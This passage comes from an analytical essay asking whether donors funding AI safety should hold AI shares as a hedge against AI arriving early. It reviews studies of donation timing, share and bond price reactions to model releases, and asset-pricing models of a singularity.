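The second part could be lower if AI arrives early, because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power and gives institutions less time to respond. Very late arrival also has downsides, including more years of exposure to war and engineered pandemics and, according to the note, a larger role for authoritarian governments.

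*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of the note with its appendix, contains two sets of estimates. In one, the future is 1.29 times as valuable if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and in the other it is 1.54 times as valuable. Each estimate comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding several bad outcomes, such as extreme concentration of power and the adoption of bad values. The two estimators disagree much more about the product itself, which for a 2027 arrival is 0.21 in one set and 0.044 in the other. The appendix also calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", so the similarity of the two ratios is only weak evidence that they are right.

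If the ratios are about right, a dollar must reduce takeover risk by 29% to 54% more in the early world to do as much good as in the later one. A dollar that reduces risk three times as much in the early world easily meets that requirement. But for the team with the two-year start-up period, a dollar reduces risk only 1.3 times as much in the early world, so it does about as much good in either world on the lower estimate and more good in the later world on the higher one.

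Forethought concluded that people who can work on takeover risk immediately probably have the most effect if AI comes early, while funders should give more attention to arrival dates nearer 2035. There are sensible reasons to expect immediate work to matter most if AI comes early. Risk is higher in that case, and fewer people are working on it. The AI safety community also has close ties to today's leading labs, which makes those labs more likely to use its findings. If AI comes later, governments or Chinese companies might be running the leading projects, and the community would find it harder to get access to them.

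The conclusion about funders depends partly on how hard it is to spend the whole community's money at short notice. For a small donor, the lead time of the work matters more. But a small donation to an established group that has a vacancy and a candidate to fill it could still be worth more if AI arrives sooner.

The value of safety money in each case also depends on what it funds. Some work assumes that people will keep control of AI and tries to improve the future that follows, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Forethought tentatively recommends planning such work around AI arriving in 2045, because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from these improvements. A donor who mainly funds this work has less reason to own AI shares as a hedge, even if money for reducing takeover risk turns out to do more good when AI arrives early.

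### Models of when to spend

Several models calculate how quickly a funder should spend. They provide little evidence about the hedge because they mostly compare the value of dollars given in different years, while the hedge depends on whether a dollar is worth more if AI arrives sooner.

The best schedule in the toy model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* is to spend 5% a year for the first decade if the median arrival date is ten years away, and nothing for the first fifty years if it is 100 years away. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. Readers noticed that the heaviest spending in their results started after the single most likely arrival date, and one asked whether that discredited the model. Spending that late can make sense if the funder's resources are growing fast enough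 to justify the risk of being late, but it is an odd plan for someone who fears an early arrival.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) came closer to comparing worlds where AI arrives at different times. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium arrival date, and then became convinced of a short one, could gain 40% in utility by changing the spending schedule, compared with 20% for the opposite correction. Planning for the wrong date therefore loses more utility when AI arrives sooner than planned. But each figure compares two schedules for the same arrival date, so these results do not show that an extra dollar would do more good if AI arrived sooner.

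Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, took a simpler approach to his own savings. He wanted to give an equal amount every year until AI makes his money irrelevant, as a compromise between letting early gifts compound and waiting for better information. If he knew that AI would arrive in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if he knew it would take ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would put half his money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. His full model spreads the arrival date over a range of years. With a median of seven years, he would give about 20% of his starting wealth at first and less later.

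Dickens's schedule limits how much any hedge can help, because much of the money is given away before AI arrives. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, and donors give at the start of each year, an average of only 55% of the starting sum is still invested during the first five years. If AI arrives at the five-year mark, a quarter of the money is unspent. The model leaves out investment returns. A commenter objected that this was unreasonable because AI investments had earned so much. Dickens replied that he would normally assume a real return of 5% a year, which would change little, and that a few spectacular years were a poor guide to the next few.

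Two models from October 2026 examine the same trade-off inside AI companies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to safety. The largest constant share it can sustain is 14.77%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. The lab does much better if it starts with more than a third and cuts the share over time, because early safety work takes few services away from customers and its results provide protection for almost the whole dangerous period.

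Waiting also has an advantage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the possibility that stronger AI models make safety research more productive and that old safety knowledge loses value as AI changes. Early research offers protection during more of AI's development, but it may be partly out of date by the time the most capable models arrive. The paper's comparison of dates for a pause in AI development shows that learning first is not necessarily best. Both papers are about computing power that a lab can redirect at will. A donor's money goes through organisations that take time to grow, which strengthens the case for starting early.

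### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Hiring would matter much less if donors could pay AI systems to do the work. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, discussed this prospect with Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast episode. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The episode argues that philanthropists should spend most of their money during that period rather than before it.

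The argument depends on AI systems that can fully replace human workers. To grow tenfold today, a charity has to find, train and manage more people. With such AI systems, it could run as many equally skilled copies as it could pay for. Donors could direct them to work on defence against biological weapons, computer security or research into the inner workings of AI models. If intellectual work becomes very cheap while large institutions are slow to adapt, philanthropists who act quickly might also get far more than usual for their money.

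MacAskill and Davidson raised several difficulties themselves. Large sums could attract fraudsters or distort a field. A richer world might offer fewer good uses for charitable money. The donor's values could change during a long wait, although the donor could guard against that by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation. MacAskill worried that learning to do philanthropy well at large scale might take a series of real-world attempts, each of which has to finish before the next can start. AI labour could then speed up the thinking without making the lessons arrive sooner. They also thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

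MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argues for 30% to 50% instead, partly because other donors' AI investments will grow too. She also has two objections that don't depend on that growth.

The more fundamental objection is that a donor who waits until AI can replace human workers, and then spends a fortune on having it solve alignment, may be waiting until people have already lost much of their influence. Carol N argues for using AI as far as possible while people can still direct what happens. The objection is strongest for the donors who most fear an AI takeover, because they would be relying on AI systems to do safety work when they are least sure that those systems are safe.

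Carol N's other objection is that some work takes calendar time. An organisation has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn trust inside and outside. Donors need practice too, because they learn what works by making grants and looking back at the results. She thinks that going quickly from small gifts to enormous ones rarely goes well. A reader added that some physical work also takes time however much AI labour is available, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories.

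The two sides' views on this are closer than their percentages. MacAskill said that the best spending today may often be the kind that lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N thinks that most ordinary giving already does this. They differ more over what the money is for. As one reader pointed out, MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he puts more weight on reaching the best of them than on preventing extinction. Someone with that view can more easily wait to see which opportunities the transition brings, while a donor who wants to prevent a disaster during the transition has less reason to save most of the money until it begins.

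If MacAskill is right, profits from AI shares that arrive during an intelligence explosion could still buy useful work, which would avoid one of the hedge's worst problems. But an explosion could happen whether AI arrives early or late. According to Forethought's research note, it is likely to be slower if AI arrives late, giving people longer to hire AI workers they can still control. If AI arrives early, there may be little time to use such workers before far more capable systems replace them. Suppose donors can hire AI researchers for six months if AI arrives early and for two years if it arrives late. Money could then be worth more if AI arrives late, particularly to a donor with more to spend than six months of good projects can absorb. In that case, MacAskill's argument could justify saving the money without justifying AI shares as a hedge, although the very high returns he expects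 from AI would still be an ordinary investor's reason to buy them.

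## Whether AI shares rise when AI advances faster

A donor who hedges with AI shares needs them to rise when AI advances faster than investors expected, because share prices already reflect the progress investors expect. So far, the evidence points to a weak positive link between surprising progress and share prices, and the link depends heavily on which companies the donor owns. Twice since the start of 2025, some AI shares fell sharply after a Chinese company released an impressive new model.

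### Yearly figures up to 2021

Dickens needed a correlation between AI shares and AI progress for his 2022 portfolio model, but nearly all the AI-themed funds he could find were less than four years old. He therefore first tested whether an industry's shares do well in years when its revenue grows quickly. Across 66 American industries between 1973 and 2013, the average correlation, weighted by industry size, was 0.21. When he subtracted the whole market's performance from both measures, the correlation fell to 0.04. Nearly all of the link came from years that were good or bad for business in general, and a donor can get that exposure from an index fund.

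Revenue is a poor measure of technical progress, so Dickens also compared semiconductor shares with three measures of progress in AI models: scores on standard tests, the computing power used in training, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). He made the same comparisons for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and for a portfolio that owned semiconductor shares and bet against the S&P 500.

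| Measure of AI progress | Years | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 | Semiconductors minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Training compute | 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters | 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens concluded that there was no reason to hedge with semiconductor shares, because the S&P 500 worked about as well. In the last column, semiconductor shares tended to beat the S&P 500 in years when models grew quickly, which is some reason to disagree. But labs train larger models by buying more chips, so the second and third rows may reflect chip sales more than AI progress.

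All nine figures come from very little data. The test-score row has at most 14 yearly observations, and the other two rows have about ten. With ten observations, a measured correlation of 0.52 is consistent with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. It would take nearly a century of yearly data to confidently distinguish a measured correlation of 0.2 from zero. Dickens allowed correlations of up to 0.9 in an earlier essay and later took 0.5 as the most a realistic hedge could achieve, but he based that limit on his judgement about messy systems in general rather than on a measurement.

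### Shares that move with AI use

Weekly data on AI use now offer many more observations. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 language models from competing companies. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens.

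Their method has three steps.

1. They took the weekly growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users, and combined the three into a single number, the AI factor, which captures as much as possible of what the three have in common.
2. For each listed American company, they estimated how closely its share price had followed the AI factor over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market.
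3. They sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure, recorded each group's return in the following week, and repeated the exercise for 108 weeks.

Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by an average of 0.604% a week, which adds up to more than 30% a year before trading costs. Excluding the weeks in which a leading developer released a model, the gap was 0.343% a week.

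This gap is a difference in average returns, not a correlation with AI progress. Shares that had been moving with AI use went on to have higher returns during two years in which weekly use on OpenRouter grew more than a thousandfold. The data contain no long slowdown, so we can't tell whether these shares would fall behind if AI slowed down.

An event study by Borri and colleagues gives more direct evidence. It examined share prices in the days around 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five days after a release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, the gap was 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Some of the gain came before the release, and the response to 36 releases by smaller developers was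 weaker.

Some shares seem to gain when leading developers release new models, but they aren't necessarily the ones a donor would think of as AI equity. Retail is the most exposed industry, while the average exposure of high-technology companies is close to zero. Among companies in the S&P 500, AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, has the highest exposure, and the chip designer AMD is among the fifteen with the most negative exposure. When Borri and colleagues adjusted for the returns on a basket of AI and robotics funds, the weekly gap was still 0.531%, so a donor could not have captured most of it by buying those funds.

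One reason for the odd ranking is that the AI factor measures how much people use AI, not how capable it is. Use can surge because prices fall or because customers switch to agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software and use many tokens. Agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from almost zero to just over half during the study. A lab could also make a large advance without releasing it, and the AI factor would not change.

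Noise probably explains part of the ranking too. The average share in the study had a weekly volatility of about 6%, so with only 13 weeks of returns, chance alone would make a typical share appear to gain or lose about 1.5 percentage points in a week of unusually strong AI growth. The average estimated gain for the most exposed fifth of shares was 2.9 points. Averaging a company's exposure over the whole period reduces the noise, but the period contains only about nine separate stretches of 13 weeks.

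### When forecasts of AI's arrival move

The hedge depends on when general AI arrives rather than on how many tokens people use. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, came closer to testing this. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and checked whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved on Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events. It moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. If AI shares are a good hedge, they should have done better around the 17 than the 13.

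Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no such pattern. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, both mostly stayed close to their average path around randomly chosen dates, whichever way the forecast had moved. The exceptions were brief and came early in the period.

This result counts against a strong link, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. If Nvidia's volatility is 50% a year, its price typically moves up or down by about 25% over 61 trading days. Averaging across 17 separate periods would reduce this noise to about 6%, but the real figure is higher because many of the periods overlap. The test could therefore miss an average gain of 10%. The 13 releases also may not have been bad news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found signs that other forecasts, such as the chance of human-level AI before 2040, had also improved around those releases. If so, the test compares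 good news with better news, and we should expect only a small difference in share prices.

The result was clearer for government bonds. Their yields, the interest rates that investors earn by holding them, fell around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward and did not change significantly around the other 13. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so bonds gained value when AI seemed to be arriving sooner. Simple theory predicts the opposite, because people who expect to be much richer soon, or who fear that they won't survive, have less reason to save, and less saving should push interest rates up. A donor who had bet on rising interest rates as a hedge against early AI would have tended to lose money in the weeks around those 17 releases.

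The bond result may depend on whether the released models are open or closed, rather than on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) adds more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to an earlier version of the study, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the open ones. Whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later made no consistent difference in this sample.

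### Strong models and falling shares

If some advances raise AI shares and others lower them, the average response could be close to zero even if each advance matters a great deal to investors. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared two model releases after which shares fell. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, also came close to the best models of its day. It cost $15, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above the price of some slightly weaker models.

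| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of semiconductor shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount after DeepSeek R1 and after Kimi K3, but different companies fell most. Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, so companies that supply computing power had the largest losses. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap to run, but it gave customers another supplier at roughly the existing price. This hurt Zhipu AI and MiniMax most, two Chinese labs that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight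 models, but they fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%. They can profit from AI through their cloud services and existing customers even if models become cheap.

Taboga warns against treating these falls as the effect of the two models. Many companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, semiconductor shares were also falling more generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have added to the falls or offset part of the models' effect, so that effect could be smaller or larger than the falls. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin, and are not directly comparable with share prices. These two releases were studied because markets fell, so we can't use them to estimate how often a strong new model lowers AI shares.

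### Who keeps the money

Faster progress can enrich an AI company's customers, suppliers or rivals instead of its shareholders. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, breaks down what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI software and services:

revenue = customers' total spending on AI × share that reaches model makers × the two labs' share of that

Suppose customers spend $1 trillion a year on AI, half of it reaches model makers, and the two labs receive 60% of that half. Their revenue is $300 billion. If faster progress doubles total spending to $2 trillion, but only 30% reaches model makers and the two labs receive only 40% of that, their revenue falls by a fifth, to $240 billion.

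How much model makers earn from an AI product depends on who owns the other things the product needs. A drug company that discovers a medicine with an AI model may keep most of the profit and pay the AI lab only for using the model, unless the lab has negotiated a royalty. Cloud companies also take a cut. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16% on those sales. Some customers eventually build their own models, as the robot maker Figure did after working with OpenAI.

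Greater efficiency can also limit revenue while use grows quickly. On the cloud platform Vercel, customers nearly doubled the number of tokens they used with OpenAI's models between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Costs may not fall to match. According to reports that Peterson cites, about 80% of Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing infrastructure either can't be cancelled or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. A price war could therefore hurt Anthropic's shareholders even if it came from a technical breakthrough that brought transformative AI closer.

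Open-weight models offer a rough test of how much this matters. In Björkegren's sample, forecasts of when AI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If share prices depended only on the expected arrival date, they should have responded similarly to both. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, as we would expect if open models divert profits from these companies. But when he included the releases from 2025, the gap for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. The estimates are very imprecise, so the test can't rule out either a large effect or no effect.

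AI progress can also lower the share prices of other technology companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examines share prices in February 2026, after Anthropic publicised the use of AI agents to modernise old business software. Over three trading days, eight companies that sell this kind of work, including IBM and Accenture, lost about 6.4% relative to seven large software and infrastructure companies. Banks, insurers and payment companies, which might have hoped to save money on upgrades, lost about 2.6%. Gong presents the analysis as exploratory, and it covers a single episode. Still, a donor who buys a broad technology fund as an AI hedge will probably own some companies that are losing business to AI.

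### Choosing what to own

A donor who owns shares in a single lab needs AI to advance quickly and that lab to be the one that profits. Suppose four labs look equally promising today. If AI arrives early, one of them rises to 8.1 times its current price and each of the others falls to half. If AI arrives late, all four fall to 0.6 times their current price. A basket with equal amounts of each lab multiplies the donor's money by 2.4 if AI arrives early and by 0.6 if it arrives late, as AI equity did in the earlier two-world example.

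In the early world, a donor who picks one lab also averages $2.40 per dollar invested, but has a 75% chance of ending up with only 50 cents, which is less than in the late world. If a dollar does twice as much good in the early world, the correlation between the donor's money and the good each dollar does is 1 for the basket and only 0.36 for the single lab.

The single lab and the basket have the same covariance with the value of money, so they do the same expected good if each dollar achieves as much as the one before. If returns diminish, the basket does more. An employee with most of their wealth in one lab could then improve the hedge by exchanging some of those shares for shares in its competitors, while keeping the same amount in AI equity.

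A real basket may leave out the lab that makes the next advance. Moonshot AI was still private when it released Kimi K3. An investor who held equal amounts of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two of its listed competitors, would have lost 26% in three days. Large technology companies offer some protection against this. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and has its own lab, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. All three also rent out computing power, so they can earn money from labs they don't own. But their other businesses dilute the hedge.

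Chipmakers can benefit whichever lab is winning, because even a newcomer that takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic needs chips to run its models. But an advance could also let labs do the same work with far fewer chips, which investors seem to have feared after DeepSeek R1. A chipmaker can also lose business to other chipmakers, so the argument for holding a basket of shares applies here too.

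Any of these investments has to beat a broad index fund, which already contains a good deal of AI. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) describes an extraordinary concentration of market value in a small group of companies that investors see as central to AI. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of an index fund and have the same returns as in the two-world example, while everything else in the fund multiplies by 1.5 in both worlds. The fund then multiplies the donor's money by 1.77 if AI arrives early and by 1.23 if it arrives late. If a dollar does twice as much good in the early world, this fund does an average of 2.385 units of good for each dollar invested, compared with 2.25 for a fund with no AI companies and 2.7 for AI shares alone. A donor who moves from the index fund to AI shares gains 0.315 units rather than 0.45, because 30% of the index fund was already in AI companies.

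A mixed basket of labs, chipmakers and cloud companies looks like the most dependable of these choices, since the donor doesn't have to guess which part of the industry will make the profits. That judgement rests on the reasoning above, as none of the studies tested such a basket against the arrival date.

### Days of prices and years of waiting

Event studies measure how investors react to news over days or weeks, while a donor may hold AI shares for ten years. A short-term price change reflects only what investors learned during that period, and they may have learned most of the news earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and Borri and colleagues found that prices had started to move before releases. A typical release might also change the expected arrival date by only a few months, while the early-AI and late-AI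 worlds could be a decade apart, and share prices may not respond in proportion to the difference in timing.

Investors' first reaction can even be in the wrong direction. Nvidia lost 17% of its value over the days in January 2025 when investors reacted to DeepSeek R1, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga attributes this growth to people using much more AI as it became cheaper, and to newer models needing more tokens for each task. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. We don't know what Nvidia would have earned without DeepSeek R1, but its later growth makes the January fall a doubtful measure of how cheaper AI affects chipmakers in the long run.

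Yearly correlations have a similar weakness, because share prices often move before progress appears in test scores. If an AI share's return each year exactly matched the surprise in AI progress one year later, and surprises in different years were unrelated, the correlation between the share's return and progress in the same year would be zero. Over ten years, however, the share's total return and total progress would have nine of their ten surprises in common, and the correlation between them would be 0.9. Someone using Dickens's method would therefore reject this share, even though it would be an excellent hedge over the decade.

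A longer period can also weaken the link. Over ten years, new labs may overtake the old ones, and customers may build their own models. Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on one leading index until Kimi K3 came out, and Zhipu lost more than a third of its market value within days. A donor who buys shares in today's leading AI companies is relying on those companies to still be earning the profits when transformative AI arrives, and price movements around past model releases can't show whether they will be.

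## What AI shares cost and what they could pay in a fast transition

Other investors may want AI shares for the same reason as the donor, and their demand raises the price. In the favourable two-world example, a dollar in AI equity became $2.40 if AI arrived early and 60 cents if it arrived late. The average was $1.50, the same as for the fund. If buyers push the share price up by 20%, a dollar buys a sixth fewer shares, so it becomes $2.00 or 50 cents and the average falls to $1.25. A dollar in the shares then yields 2.25 units of good, the same as a dollar in the fund, so the hedge no longer has any benefit.

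People pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back, because money matters more to them after a fire than in an ordinary year. Investors likewise accept a lower average return on assets that pay off when they are in trouble than on assets that pay off when they are already doing well. The price of the donor's hedge therefore depends on whether the investors who set share prices expect AI to make them poorer or richer.

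### A household that AI makes poorer

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) works through the case in which investors become poorer. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface and an appendix about how they produced it. He gave them an outline and a set of tests, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. He states in the preface that Proposition 3, about when a household would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The proposition holds if the model leaves out extinction, and the results on share prices don't depend on it.

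In the model, a typical household sets the prices of listed shares. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the main version, three things then happen.

1. Total consumption in the economy rises by 50%.
2. The household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The rest goes to people who own private stakes in AI companies.
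3. Listed AI companies go from paying 15% of all dividends to paying 32%. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times.

Chen gives the household a risk aversion of 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.16 times as much to it after its consumption falls by a quarter. The household would like to own what the AI owners have, but it can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private labs, and some of the companies that will profit don't exist yet. Listed AI shares are the best substitute, so the household bids up their price. If it could buy the private stakes too, most of that increase would disappear.

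The table shows Chen's exact results as price-dividend ratios, meaning the price of a share divided by a year's dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
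| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. A simpler formula in the paper greatly exaggerates this gap. With the same settings, it gives a price-to-dividend ratio of about 76 for AI shares and 13 for the others. The formula also multiplies AI dividends by 3.2 at every later singularity, which is impossible because AI companies already pay 32% of all dividends after the first one and have less room to grow.

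At these prices, the hedge costs about 2.6 percentage points of return a year, assuming a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no extinction risk. In a year without a singularity, AI shares return about 5.8%, compared with 9.7% for other shares. In a year with one, AI shares multiply the owner's money by 2.5 and other shares by 1.3. The average returns are therefore 7.3% for AI shares and 9.9% for other shares. The AI fund in the earlier illustration, with a correlation of 0.3, had a mission-correlated return of 2.4% a year, which would not quite cover the cost.

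The donor's break-even point equals the household's figure of 3.16. At these prices, AI shares do more expected good than other shares only if a dollar does more than 3.16 times as much good after a singularity as it does otherwise. If it does only twice as much good, the donor should prefer the other shares, even though AI shares pay more when money does more good. Roth Tran's equation allows for a lower expected return. Chen's model gives a reason to expect one, and implies that a donor should buy the hedge only if their need for money rises more than other investors' does.

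### When the danger is extinction

The risk that a singularity kills everyone lowers the price of AI shares, because the household couldn't spend the dividends. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities kill everyone, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. Without the extinction risk, they would cost twice as much.

Chen's household wants money to live on after a disaster, so greater extinction risk reduces what it will pay for AI shares. A safety donor wants money earlier, to prevent the disaster, and that money may become more valuable as the risk rises. The hedge could therefore become cheaper when the donor has more use for it.

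The timing is less convenient for a safety donor, because in the model AI dividends jump only after the singularity, when the donor may have little left to do. The donor's profit has to come earlier, from share prices rising as investors realise that a singularity has become more likely. The table gives a rough idea of how large that rise could be, although the household in Chen's model treats the probability as fixed. If the yearly chance goes from 0.2% to 1%, with no extinction risk, AI shares rise from 11.5 to 26.5 times their dividends, a gain of 130%. Other shares gain 32%. If investors also come to believe that a fifth of singularities would cause extinction, the gains fall to 78% and 19%. The donor would still be much richer, but the news would have to come long enough before the singularity for the donor to use the money.

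### Whether investors really pay for this insurance

There is little direct evidence for Chen's premium. The paper notes that the NASDAQ, a share index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but also that part of the difference reflects earnings growth and that the S&P 500 contains many AI companies too. A high price could simply mean that investors expect high profits.

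The size of the premium also depends heavily on the model's settings. In a more extreme version, the economy grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. If the government doesn't help the household, the equations give no finite price for AI shares. Because the model can produce a premium of almost any size, it is better evidence that the premium could exist than of how large it is.

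In other models, shareholders might earn extra for taking the risk. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from technology companies' spending. The five largest American technology companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, mostly in computing infrastructure, and forecast roughly double that for 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this spending makes sense only if AI-sector productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7, and they allow for further jumps of the same size. In their calculations, the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) rises by about three percentage points.

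They assume that wages adjust smoothly, so an AI boom makes the typical investor richer. Shares then pay most when investors need money least, so investors buy them only at a price low enough to offer a high return. A donor who needs money in a boom would therefore earn extra return for holding the hedge, rather than giving some up. However, their estimate is for shares as a whole, while Chen compares AI shares with other shares. Both could be right, and if so, a donor might do better with an index fund and some leverage than with AI shares.

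Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, finds an even larger effect in a model where AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the equity premium from 6% to over 20%. These models differ partly on who gains from AI, which nobody yet knows, so a donor can't assume that the hedge is either expensive or free.

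### How higher interest rates can lower share prices

Faster AI progress could also change the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. Suppose a company will pay its owners $100 in ten years and nothing before then. At an interest rate of 5%, that payment is worth $61 today. Then news about AI doubles the expected payment to $200 but raises the interest rate to 15%. The payment is now worth $49, so the share price has fallen by a fifth even though the expected payment has doubled. The price would have stayed the same if the interest rate had risen to about 12.5%.

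Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push interest rates up a long way. Such investors would save less, expecting to be either much richer or dead. In the simplest models,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + growth rate ÷ elasticity

The "real" rate is the interest rate after inflation. The elasticity measures how willing people are to postpone spending in return for interest. Chow and his co-authors compared growth forecasts with interest rates in many countries and found that, on average, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with interest rates about half a point higher. They define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world growth above 30% a year. If growth rose from 2% to 30% and this relationship held, interest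 rates would rise by about 15 points. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, in which growth forecasts accounted for at most 27% of the variation in interest rates.

If profits keep pace with the economy, faster growth raises average share prices when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers them when it is below 1. For example, share prices rise if each extra point of growth adds only half a point to interest rates. The paper also cites a study of mortgages that puts the elasticity at 0.1, in which case an extra point of growth would add ten points to interest rates and shares would fall sharply. One sentence in the paper states this relationship backwards, but the mortgage example beside it has the right direction. AI companies' profits could grow much faster than the economy, so their shares might rise even if the average share fell.

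### What bond prices have done so far

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in an online post in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast episode recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

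Bond yields have even fallen around major model releases, mainly those after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi first found this in 2025 for 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, when the median fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for most of the bonds they studied. In their 2026 revision, they report average falls of a similar size across 30 releases, lasting about six weeks. They adjusted for testing many bonds, which makes it easier to find a pattern by luck. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, chance alone would produce a result as strong as theirs about 13% of the time for all 30 releases, and 4% of the time for those after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

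If the formula above is right, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or by thinking extreme outcomes less likely. These outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs money. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those declines add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points, which they describe as surprisingly large. Bonds would be useless both in extinction and in a world of such wealth, so bond prices can't show which of the two investors have in mind, though the difference matters to a safety donor.

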